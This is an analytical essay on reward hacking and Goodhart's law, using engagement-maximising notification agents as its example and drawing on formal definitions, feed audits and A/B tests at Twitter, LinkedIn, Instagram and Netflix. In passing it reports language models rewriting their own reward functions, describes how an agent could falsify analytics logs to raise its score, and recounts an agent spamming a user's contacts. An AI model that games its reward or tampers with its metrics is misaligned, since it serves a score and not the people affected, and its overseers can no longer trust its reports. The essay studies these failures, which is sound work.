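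Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show how much a metric can safely leave out. The robot can clean any of three equally important rooms, and each room is either cleaned or not. A metric that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms, but one that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Roughly, a metric is unhackable only if everything it omits matters no more in total than any single thing it includes. Counting notification opens fails this condition, because one extra open rarely outweighs the annoyance, the risk of losing the user and the possibility that the message was worthless.

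### How much the definition proves

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition "canonical" but notes, as Skalse and colleagues do, that it is particularly strict. A proxy is hackable if an agent could hack it, even though many agents never will. The definition also counts switches that an optimiser is unlikely to find. For example, an agent that learns to wash dishes could in theory score badly at dishes and solve climate change, which would technically make the pair hackable but is not a practical concern. In the notification example, the harmful switch is the easiest one to find, since the agent only has to send more notifications.

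The definition also applies regardless of the size of the harm. In the worked example, the user loses 0.05 units when notifications go from 1 a day to 2, and 0.95 units when they go from 1 to 20. Either loss is enough to make the pair hackable. Skalse and colleagues suggest a looser version that would disregard losses below a chosen threshold.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) offers a rival definition, which compares the agent with a base policy such as ordinary human behaviour. A proxy is a measure that correlates with the true reward under that base policy, and reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy achieves less true reward than the base policy did. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars joined a stream of human drivers and earned reward for the average speed of traffic. With human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter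 commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. In all five test environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, and optimising it without restraint led to a worse result than the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition deals better than Skalse and colleagues' with metrics that were never any good. If a firm rewarded its agent for how much battery its notifications used, the agent would drain batteries and users would gain nothing. Skalse and colleagues' definition would very likely class battery use and user benefit as a hackable pair. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, there would be no proxy to hack, because battery use never tracked anything users wanted.

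The disadvantage is that the verdict depends on the baseline, so a company with a bad record would find the test easy to pass. Suppose the company in the worked example had always sent 20 notifications a day, and a new agent cut this to 9. The agent would improve on the base policy and so would not count as reward hacking, even though 9 a day still leaves the user worse off than none.

### The OpenClaw messages

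The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes an incident from early 2026. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, had set up OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a language model, to send him a news digest every morning. After he gave it access to iMessage, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts.

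This looks very much like the always-send agent, but the reports don't show that OpenClaw was pursuing a reward. They mention no score for messages sent or answered, no instruction to raise one, and no technical cause. Boyd blamed software "glued together haphazardly", and OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said it was unfinished.

By default, OpenClaw wakes every 30 minutes, reads a checklist and decides whether to do anything, according to United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine*. Incoming messages and other outside events also wake it. At one message per half-hour, 500 messages would take more than ten days. Boyd began using the software at the end of January, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) is dated 4 February, so the timer alone probably doesn't explain the flood. The agent may have sent many messages each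 time it woke, or replies may have kept waking it in a self-triggering loop. On the published evidence, the incident is a runaway loop, and calling it reward hacking would be a guess. A prompt that told the agent to get replies, or logs showing that it sent more messages after each reply, would change that.

### Whose goal counts

A firm that earns money from every open and cares about nothing else could argue that an agent sending 20 notifications a day is doing exactly what it was asked to do, and so isn't reward hacking. The formal definition can't settle this, because it assumes that someone has already specified the true reward. Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), doubts that attempts to identify a single, privileged "specified goal" for an AI system will survive much scrutiny.

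The boat race has the same ambiguity. Krakovna and colleagues point out that finding a loophole is a good sign to researchers testing whether an algorithm can learn to score points, and a failure only to someone who wants the boat to race. They add that there is no objective way to separate such behaviour from welcome ingenuity, such as the Go program AlphaGo's pivotal move against the champion Lee Sedol, which astonished human experts.

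Anyone who says an agent is reward hacking has to specify whose goal it failed. In the notification example, the goal could be that of the engineers who designed the metric, the firm that employs them or the user. If the engineers used opens as a proxy for useful notifications, the agent that sends 20 a day has hacked their metric. Users are also worse off, whatever anyone at the company intended.

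For the firm, whether this counts as reward hacking depends on its time horizon. If it wants as many opens as possible over a year, the agent has failed it too, because 1 notification a day would have brought in more opens in the original example.

The objection does succeed in the version of the example where users almost never switch notifications off. In that version, sending 20 notifications a day serves the firm even over a year, but leaves users worse off. This is a conflict of interest between the firm and its users, and calling it reward hacking would shift the blame from the firm to its software. Engineers can offer a better measure of what users value, but the firm has no reason to adopt it unless users, regulators or competitors give it one.

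Firms seldom say they want engagement alone. Meta describes spammy notifications as a problem to fix, which implies that it meant clicks to be a proxy for something else. Such statements may be self-serving, so what a company does after learning of the harm is better evidence of its aims. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o despite good results in A/B tests.

### Intent and awareness

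Neither formal definition of reward hacking mentions knowledge or intent, although the word "hacking" suggests both. The definitions compare what policies achieve, and a policy can be as simple as always sending a notification. Shah and colleagues take the same approach to goal misgeneralisation. They define a goal as a task that the system's behaviour performs well, whether or not the system represents that goal or has any "desire" to pursue it.

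*Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking in language models, distinguishes reward hacking from strategic deception. It argues that an imperfect reward and strong enough training pressure can produce hacking in otherwise well-behaved models. Selection through A/B tests can likewise make a company's notifications misleading without any person or machine deciding to mislead.

Leaving intent out of the definition lets a company establish from records of its agent's behaviour that the agent is hacking a metric, without first settling what the agent knew. Researchers can test separately whether language models recognise that they are taking a shortcut.

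What a system has learned to pursue matters for predicting what it will do next. Carlsmith distinguishes a model that learns to get gold coins, because training rewards this, from one that learns to care about the reward process itself. An agent that has learned to get people to open notifications gains nothing from a false entry in the logs, but one that has learned to maximise its recorded score does, so if it can edit the analytics code, it has a reason to ignore users altogether.

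## Why engagement can rise while users are worse off

An agent that has learned to get people to open notifications, and never touches the logs, still helps users only if opens go with benefit. The case for thinking that they do has four premises:

- People act on what they want, so a person who opens a notification wanted it.
- The log is accurate, so each recorded open is a person choosing to read a message.
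- The agent caused the action, which would not have happened otherwise.
- The link between action and benefit survives when an agent optimises for the action.

All four are often true, which is why engagement metrics work as well as they do. But if any one fails, the score can rise without users gaining anything.

### Do people act on what they want?

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that choices show what people want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model what happens when choices are a poor guide to what people want. They assume the platform cares only about its users' welfare but can observe only their behaviour. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the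 bowl away.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item in the feed appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the app in the first place, and the model counts only its benefit as the user's real benefit. Four numbers describe the situation:

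- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user continues for as long as the items keep hooking the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. The averages for a whole visit are therefore

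items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both figures are zero. The table below applies the formulas to invented numbers, with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items seen | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
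| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.909 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more again | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Two of these changes double the length of a visit from 5 items to 10. One doubles the user's benefit and the other halves it, but a platform that sees only the length of visits cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more moreish, visits get longer until the user abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximises engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. But if moreish items are also more enjoyable, adding some can make the user better off, up to a point.

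The model does not include notifications, which could lead to worse outcomes for users. In the model, net benefit never falls below zero because the reflective self can refuse to visit. Someone who taps a notification on impulse skips that decision. With the content in the last row of the table, each such visit would leave the user 1.5 units worse off on average.

Engagement can also be misleading when nobody acts on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone looking for a video on how to pair earphones with a phone, who will spend longer watching several poor videos than one good one. Likewise, users have to open the notification "There is an update on your delivery" to get information that could have been in the notification itself, such as "Your parcel arrives at 3 p.m." *Evaluating for the long term* cites an experiment in which Bing deliberately made its search results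 less relevant. People put more effort into refining their searches, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

Defenders of revealed preference can reasonably reply that what people say in surveys may not predict what they do, and may reflect what they think the researcher wants to hear. People's considered preferences aren't always right either. Someone who claims to want serious news but watches comedy after a hard day may be choosing well. The experiments with chronological feeds described earlier also support these defenders. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) adds that users whom Twitter kept on such a feed had about 38% fewer impressions (posts shown to them) a day.

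Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, maximising engagement leaves users almost as well off as possible if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. An app that sends notifications only for personal messages from friends might come close to meeting these conditions, but one that can choose from millions of videos probably doesn't.

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, found that people used their phones substantially less when they could set limits on their future screen time. Using a model of habit and self-control, they estimated that 31% of social media use is caused by self-control problems and is therefore use people would rather avoid. The rest has other causes, so engagement does carry information about what people want. But the use an agent adds may be very different from average use. If people already read everything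 they care about, the agent can add little except what they would rather skip.

### What an open records

Even when people do what they want, the log can be misleading about what they did. Some people tap a notification the moment the phone buzzes, before reading it. Others open one to clear the badge, the small number on an app's icon that counts unread items. The log records these taps the same way as a tap from someone who was glad of the message.

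*Evaluating for the long term* cites a Pinterest test, run for more than a year, in which notification badges raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. These figures don't separate the extra visitors who found something they liked from those who only wanted to clear the badge.

Some recorded opens come from software rather than people. E-mail senders commonly detect an open when the reader's mail program downloads a tiny image, so a program that downloads images in advance registers opens for messages nobody has read. An AI assistant that goes through its owner's notifications could likewise cause an app to record opens for notifications the owner hasn't read.

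A small number of automated readers can badly distort what an agent learns. Suppose 50 of an app's 1,000 users have software that opens every notification, and the other 950 users open 10% of theirs. A message to everyone gets 145 opens, about a third of them automatic. Now suppose the agent may notify only 100 people and picks those most likely to open. It will choose all 50 automated readers first, and can then expect 55 opens, 50 of them from software. The agent's open rate has risen from 14.5% to 55%, while the number of people reading its messages has fallen from 95 to 5.

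### What the notification caused

The agent causes every notification open, but a user who opens one might have visited the app anyway. Suppose an app has 1,000 regular users and 1,000 occasional users. Without a notification, 90% of the regular users and 10% of the occasional users visit on any given day. A notification raises these figures to 92% and 30%.

| Group | Visits without a notification | Visits with one | Incremental effect |
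|---|---|---|---|
| Regular users | 900 | 920 | 20 |
| Occasional users | 100 | 300 | 200 |

If the agent can notify only one group and scores a point for each notified person who visits, it will choose the regular users, because they would earn it 920 points rather than 300. Yet notifying the occasional users would produce ten times as many extra visits. The open rate has the same bias, because many regular users will tap the notification instead of the app's icon for visits they would have made anyway.

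The agent has learned to predict who will visit, but the company needs to know whose behaviour a notification would change. More data of the same kind will not fix this. Participants in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the long term* pointed out that active users engage more now and stay longer, partly for reasons unconnected with the product, such as having more free time. The paper also cites a 21-month experiment on how many adverts to play at Pandora, the music service. Compared with the experiment's results, estimates from ordinary usage data were often biased, even with detailed statistical controls. They sometimes had the wrong sign, so a harmful change would have looked helpful. An A/B test that withholds notifications from one group avoids the problem.

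Users can still regret an incremental visit, so getting causation right doesn't restore the first premise. A notification can also be very useful without causing a visit. Someone who reads "Your 8:15 train is cancelled" on a locked screen has no reason to open the app.

### Four ways optimisation breaks the link

Suppose a company has checked all this and found that, among its current notifications, the ones that get more opens are more useful. Goodhart's law still applies once an agent starts maximising opens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways the relationship can break down, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

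Regressional Goodhart arises because a metric is the goal plus some error, and choosing the highest scores selects for both. Suppose a notification's score for opens is the sum of its usefulness and its catchiness, measured in points above average. If the two are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread, notifications that score 4 points above average will, on average, be only 2 points above average in usefulness. The agent still picks more useful messages than it would at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest form to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for the error. Here the correction halves every score, which gives the company realistic expectations but leaves the same notification ranked first.

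Errors in the metric are more dangerous when they can be very large. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the same simple model, in which the metric equals the goal plus an error. Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. But if the errors follow a power law, in which enormous values are rare but not negligible, and extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal, the metric and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Most notifications gain little from being misleading, but a few, such as a false warning that a stranger has logged in to the user's account, might get so many opens that they push the useful ones off the top of the list.

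In extremal Goodhart, optimisation takes the agent beyond the range in which anyone observed the relationship. Suppose an app has always sent between one and three notifications a day, and the people who got three were happier with it than those who got one. A model fitted to these data might predict that twenty would be better still. The prediction could be wrong because the true relationship is a curve that looks straight over a short range, or because something changes abruptly at a certain point, for instance if the phone starts bundling the app's notifications into a silent summary. *Embedded Agency* notes that sharp changes of this kind make extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate than the regressional form.

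Causal Goodhart can happen without extreme values or measurement errors. Having many close friends on an app probably makes people both open more of its notifications and get more out of it. If the company makes the notifications louder, people will open more of them but won't have any more friends. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for language models. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a system that scores answers may learn to reward length. Selecting answers with high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

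In adversarial Goodhart, someone else with different goals exploits the metric. If the app turns creators' posts into notifications and pays the creators for each open, some will write alarming headlines, and others will set up fake accounts to open their own notifications. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which British officials offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill for the reward.

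An AI agent can also be the adversary. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described this as a future possibility, because the models in its experiments were too weak to manipulate their scores strategically. By 2024, language models in the tampering experiment described earlier had occasionally rewritten their own reward functions.

These forms need different responses. More data can reduce a regressional error, but it won't fix the problem with louder alerts, because the measurements there are already accurate and the intervention breaks the link between engagement and user benefit. A cap on daily notifications keeps the agent within the range the company has observed, but it doesn't stop creators from using fake accounts.

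### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

Twitter's main timeline is a good test of the argument because the company optimised it heavily for engagement, and its own A/B tests showed that it increased the time people spent on Twitter. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, an audit by Smitha Milli and colleagues, compared what the timeline showed people with what they said they wanted to see.

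The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, saying what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

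The table gives the differences between the two timelines in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings typically varied within the chronological timeline. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

| Outcome | Algorithmic compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
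| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this: political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so the audit does not show that engagement ranking gave them a worse timeline by their own account. It does show that a system that clearly increased use barely increased stated satisfaction, and reduced it for political tweets. The researchers had expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because companies test whether people come back, but readers were both happier and angrier.

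Following stated preferences has drawbacks too. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers took the 20 or so tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted to see. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

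The audit captured each timeline at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The chronological timeline was also an imperfect baseline. An algorithm influences whom people follow, so some of its effects may already have been present in both timelines.

A later study of the same platform, by then renamed X, found a similar gap using a different measure. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated negatively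 with the user's own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are partly responsible. People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and those Democrats replied to went slightly against their values on average. X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to argue, the system counts their objections as interest and shows them more posts they object to. This explanation still needs an experimental test, and the data on individual behaviour are limited to 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people.

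Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. All but four of the 38 eligible respondents engaged with lower-quality news than they said they wanted. The researchers interviewed 20 of the people with this gap and asked them to build a news feed for a fictional person. Participants found the feeds they built more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement. This result is weak evidence about what they would enjoy themselves, since people may choose more responsibly for someone else.

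Unlike these three studies, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured how living with one feed or the other affects people. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was turned off, which supports the worry about Milli and colleagues' baseline. But it did not significantly change how hostile people felt towards the other party, so the reactions that the audit recorded after single tweets may not last. Although engagement rose, there was no detectable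 change in how satisfied people were with their lives.

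## What experiments on real notification systems found

In the studies of Twitter's feed, researchers asked people what they thought of it. Companies that test notification systems mostly measure behaviour, counting visits, opens and opt-outs in randomly chosen groups. These tests can still show whether sending more notifications raises a firm's metrics, as it does for the always-send agent, and whether the gain lasts.

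### More notifications, more daily users

Twitter came close to testing the always-send agent on real people. For 33 days, O'Brien and colleagues kept each user on one of several rules for deciding which notifications to send. The comparison group kept Twitter's existing system, with its threshold for each type of user. Three groups got every notification up to a daily limit, which was the normal limit for the first group, one notification higher for the second and two higher for the third. Three more groups got learned policies that used the model of streaks.

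To build that model, the engineers split each user's history in half. The first half gave the user's normal open rate. In the second half, they measured how much the open rate rose or fell after a run of opened or ignored notifications. One ignored message ends a run of opens, so someone who has opened three in a row has a streak of 3, and ignoring the next one takes it straight to −1. For each type of user and each streak, this gave a factor f, the open rate at that streak divided by the normal one. The engineers then moved each factor closer to 1:

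adjusted factor = 1 + κ × (f − 1)

As before, κ is the share of the pattern assumed to be causal. Suppose, with invented figures, that people who have ignored five notifications in a row open 40% fewer than normal, so f is 0.6. The adjusted factor is then 0.92 if κ is 0.2, and 0.76 if κ is 0.6. A higher κ increases the agent's expected loss from each ignored notification, so the agent generally sends only when the chance of an open is higher. The engineers could not work out the true κ from their data, so they tried three values.

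| Policy | Daily limit | Notifications sent | Open rate | Daily active users | Reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | Normal | +16.78% | −11.97% | +0.41% | +0.08% |
| Send everything | +1 | +22.10% | −14.40% | +0.46% | 0.00% |
| Send everything | +2 | +24.95% | −15.52% | +0.50% | −0.08% |
| Learned, κ = 0.2 | +2 | −5.79% | +7.96% | +0.20% | +0.09% |
| Learned, κ = 0.4 | Normal | −13.08% | +14.48% | −0.34% | +0.10% |
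| Learned, κ = 0.6 | +1 | −12.65% | +14.72% | −0.22% | +0.08% |

The figures are changes relative to the existing system. The changes in sends, open rate and daily active users are all statistically significant, but none of the changes in reachability are.

The always-send agent with a higher limit sent the most notifications and did best on daily active users, one of Twitter's key metrics. It beat the best learned policy by 0.3 percentage points, while the two stricter learned policies lost users. A company choosing by this metric alone would have launched the always-send agent.

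Sending 25% more notifications brought only about 5.6% more opens, assuming the open rate is total opens divided by total sends. People therefore opened the extra notifications at less than a quarter of the usual rate. These opens still raised the metric, because each one made a user count as active for the day.

Reachability went from +0.08% to −0.08% as the limit rose, the direction one would expect if the notifications were driving people away. But people rarely change this setting, and the differences were small enough to be chance, so the test left open whether sending everything would shrink Twitter's audience.

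O'Brien and colleagues prefer the learned policy with κ at 0.2, since it sent fewer notifications than the existing system, had a higher open rate and still gained daily users. That choice is sensible, but it depends on treating fewer notifications as a benefit, which the count of daily active users does not include. The test is also weak evidence about κ, because κ and the daily limit changed together. The team could not try every combination, since the test was long and they did not want to annoy people. Among the learned policies, a higher limit always went with a better result for daily users. The policy with the highest limit gained users, and the one with the normal limit lost the most.

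The averages also hide differences between users. When everything was sent, the two least active types of user received many more notifications but opened few more. O'Brien and colleagues warn that this could drive these users away if they dislike the notifications they leave unopened.

### Sending fewer without losing visits

LinkedIn has reported several policies that cut notifications and raised visits at the same time. Yuan and colleagues trained an agent to time notifications that could wait, with a reward for each visit. It learned from a week of records in which the existing system had sometimes chosen at random, so that the data included decisions the system would not normally make. In a week-long A/B test against LinkedIn's threshold rule, the new policy changed four measures, all by statistically significant amounts:

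- Sessions rose by 0.30%.
- Notifications fell by 3.49%.
- The click-through rate rose by 4.53%.
- Unfollows, in which a user opts out of a kind of notification, fell by 4.37%.

The fall in unfollows suggests that people were probably less annoyed in total, but Yuan and colleagues attribute it mainly to the lower volume of notifications. Unfollows per notification fell by only about 0.9%, which supports their explanation, since it means the average notification was about as irritating as before. The researchers also name the one-week period as a limitation and would like to know what happens over a year.

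A second LinkedIn team found that an agent can send too many notifications even when it is penalised for each one. In *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022) rewarded the agent for visits and predicted clicks and subtracted a fixed amount for each notification sent. They considered the penalty necessary because they expected an agent with a single positive reward to do badly on the guardrail metrics. They compared two learning methods.

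| Measure | Standard method | Conservative method |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications sent | +7.72% | −1.73% |
| Click-through rate | −7.79% | +2.26% |
| Sessions | No significant change | +0.24% |
| Weekly active users | −0.69% | +0.18% |

The standard method tends to overestimate the value of actions that are rare in its training data. For example, it can overestimate the value of sending a notification in an unusual situation, and because it learns only from old records, it can't correct the error by trying the action and observing the result. The conservative method deliberately lowers such estimates. Prabhakar and colleagues launched the conservative version to all users.

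The standard policy's over-sending does not look like reward hacking. Each extra notification incurred a penalty, and the visits that should have offset it did not appear. The policy's estimate of how users would respond was wrong, and LinkedIn's ordinary metrics revealed the error. The result also limits what one can conclude from Twitter, where sending more notifications increased the number of active users. At LinkedIn, a policy that sent more had fewer active users, although it may also have sent the wrong notifications or sent them to the wrong people.

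By 2025 LinkedIn had replaced this agent with a decision transformer, a model that treats past decisions as a sequence, much as a language model treats text. *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model learns which actions went with which later results. To choose an action, it estimates the range of results it could expect for a user, picks a good one, such as the 70th percentile, and predicts the action that goes with it. The results still combine visits, predicted clicks and a penalty for notification volume. In one-week tests on 2% of users, the new system raised sessions by 0.72% over its predecessor while sending 1.68% fewer notifications, with no significant change in the click-through rate.

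Engineers can adjust the target for each kind of result separately. When Ocejo and colleagues aimed for a higher percentile on clicks, the actual click-through rate went up. This makes it easier to steer the agent towards whatever the company wants, but the company still has to decide which results to aim for. The A/B results cover sessions, volume and click-through rate, so they don't show whether fewer people opted out.

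Instagram cut its notification volume by changing how it chose recipients. In October 2022 Meta described its daily digest, a notification that lists new stories from a user's contacts. A model predicted how likely each person was to click, and Instagram dropped the digests that were unlikely to be clicked. The click rate rose, but many of the remaining digests went to people who used Instagram heavily and would have seen the stories anyway. This is the same mistake as in the invented example of regular and occasional users.

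Meta could not simply stop notifying its active users, because some of them might be active on account of the notifications. It therefore ran an experiment that dropped each eligible digest with a probability of 50%. From the results, it trained a model to estimate

incremental value = P(active if sent) − P(active if dropped)

and sent digests only where this difference was large. Meta reports that volume fell substantially compared with the click model and that engagement did not decline. It gives no figures, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed. Being active is also still a measure of engagement. The new model finds people whose behaviour a digest will change, and some of them may have been happier not opening the app.

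Instagram's more recent change targets repetition. In 2025 Meta described a system that takes the score from its engagement models and multiplies it by a penalty if the notification resembles recent ones:

final score = engagement score × (1 − w₁p₁) × (1 − w₂p₂) × …

Each p is 1 if the notification is too similar in one respect, such as its author or the part of the app it promotes, and 0 otherwise. The weights w set how much each kind of repetition lowers the score. For example, if the weights were 0.5 for the same author and 0.2 for the same part of the app, a notification that repeats both would keep 40% of its score and might no longer be good enough to send.

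Meta says that this significantly reduced daily volume and raised the click-through rate, but again gives no figures. Total clicks could still have fallen, since fewer notifications were sent. The penalty should also do little about misleading notifications if each comes from a new author.

The LinkedIn and Instagram results suggest that even carefully tuned systems were sending notifications that did nothing for the company. Removing those is easy to justify, since users get fewer interruptions and the company loses no visits. It is harder to justify removing notifications that people would rather not get but that do bring them back. Many of the notifications in Twitter's results may have been of this kind, but the company had no measure that would identify them.

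### What changes after the first month

The Facebook test mentioned earlier ran for more than a year. Sending only relevant notifications first cut usage and later raised it. The summary of the test in *Evaluating for the long term* is based on a 2022 post by Meta's analytics team. According to the post's title, the change raised both user satisfaction and app usage.

This is the best evidence that sending fewer notifications can eventually benefit a company. Facebook's early results were misleadingly negative, so a team with a two-week deadline would have been inclined to reject the change. The published summary does not give the size of the effect or say when usage overtook the comparison group, so it is unclear whether a test as long as Twitter's would have been long enough to detect the benefit.

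Pinterest's badge test, published in 2015, came out differently. The badges initially raised daily active users by 7%, and this gain shrank to 2.5% but never disappeared. An early reading would have overstated the benefit almost threefold, but launching the badges on that basis would still have been the right decision for daily active users. The two results are compatible because Facebook removed notifications that people had little use for, while Pinterest added a small, permanent prompt, which people can get used to without completely ignoring it.

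Two tests on feeds suggest how long a reversal can take. YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in the holdout. Facebook tried the opposite and removed many of its quality measures for a random group of users. The measures against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts mattered most. After a month, those users were seeing about 0.4% more posts and were more active on most metrics, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

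These differences make it hard to know how long a test must run. Three months would have been enough at YouTube, but if Facebook had stopped its test after one month, it would have concluded that clickbait was good for business.

### How often early results mislead

Most people who run short tests do not think cases like these make the tests generally untrustworthy. *Evaluating for the long term* came out of a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, most of whom did not think effects commonly change sign between the short and the long run. They thought published accounts make reversals seem more frequent than they are, because a reversal makes a better story. Usually, as at Pinterest, the size of the effect changes but its direction does not.

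The participants named three exceptions. The first is changes to the quality or relevance of content, as in the Facebook and YouTube tests. The second is games that extract more money from players and then lose them. The third is certain price tests, such as Airbnb's, where the delay between booking and stay distorts early results.

Two companies have published evidence from many experiments. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. This suggests that such reversals are rare, but it doesn't rule out gains that fade to nothing or losses too small to reach significance.

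In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of data on 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalisation algorithms to predict their results at 63 days, then compared the predictions with the actual results. The two agreed in about 95% of cases on whether the effect was positive, negative or not significant. No version that looked good enough to launch at 14 days was significantly harmful at 63 days.

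The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because about 79% of the effects were not significant at two months, and a rule that always predicted "no significant effect" would have been right that often. The launch figures are more informative. Of the versions that qualified for launch on the two-week prediction, 79% also qualified at two months. The prediction identified 65% of all the versions that qualified at two months. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is good enough, because shorter tests let a company run more of them, and running about 53% more would make up for the missed improvements.

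Netflix's 63-day result is an average that includes the first 14 days, so some agreement with the 14-day result is also built in. Suppose a change gains one unit a day for six weeks and then loses one unit a day for three. Its 63-day average is still positive, so it counts as a success even though it is doing harm by the end. A test of this kind would miss a reversal that takes as long as Facebook's second one did.

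Chance can also make early and late results agree. If the group that gets the new version happens to have more heavy users, that group will look better after two weeks and after two months, even if the new version has no effect. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), a Google study, found such correlated noise in the company's tests. The study still concluded that short-run effects usually point in the same direction as long-run effects.

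The experts say that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies reserve long tests for their most important changes and stop testing obviously bad ones early, so there are few records of what a harmful change does over a year. This probably hides some reversals, but it is hard to say how many.

It would be wrong to infer from a low overall rate that notification agents are safe.

A low overall rate of reversals describes the changes that product teams happen to try, most of which do very little. An agent that maximises opens will look for any change that increases them, and making messages less relevant or more misleading is among the easiest. Such changes affect quality and relevance, one of the three areas where the experts find reversals more common. The participants also warned against applying lessons from one kind of experiment to another, and Netflix tested personalisation, not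 notifications.

### How closely real systems resemble the example

In the Twitter test, as in the worked example, a policy that sent more notifications did better on a metric the company cared about, even though it pleased people less often. The changes were much smaller at Twitter. Going from 1 notification a day to 20 multiplied opens almost fivefold in the example, while Twitter's most aggressive policy sent a quarter more notifications and gained half a per cent in daily users. Twitter's always-send groups still had a daily limit, so the test cannot show what an agent without one would do.

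The example assumed that 1% of ignored notifications lead someone to switch notifications off, which now looks far too high. Twitter does not publish how many notifications its users got, but if they got one a day, a 25% increase would have added about eight over the 33 days, nearly all of them ignored. At a risk of 1% each, those eight would have led about 8% of users to switch notifications off. The measured fall in reachability was 0.08%, which is roughly what a risk of 0.01% would produce, and even that fall may be noise.

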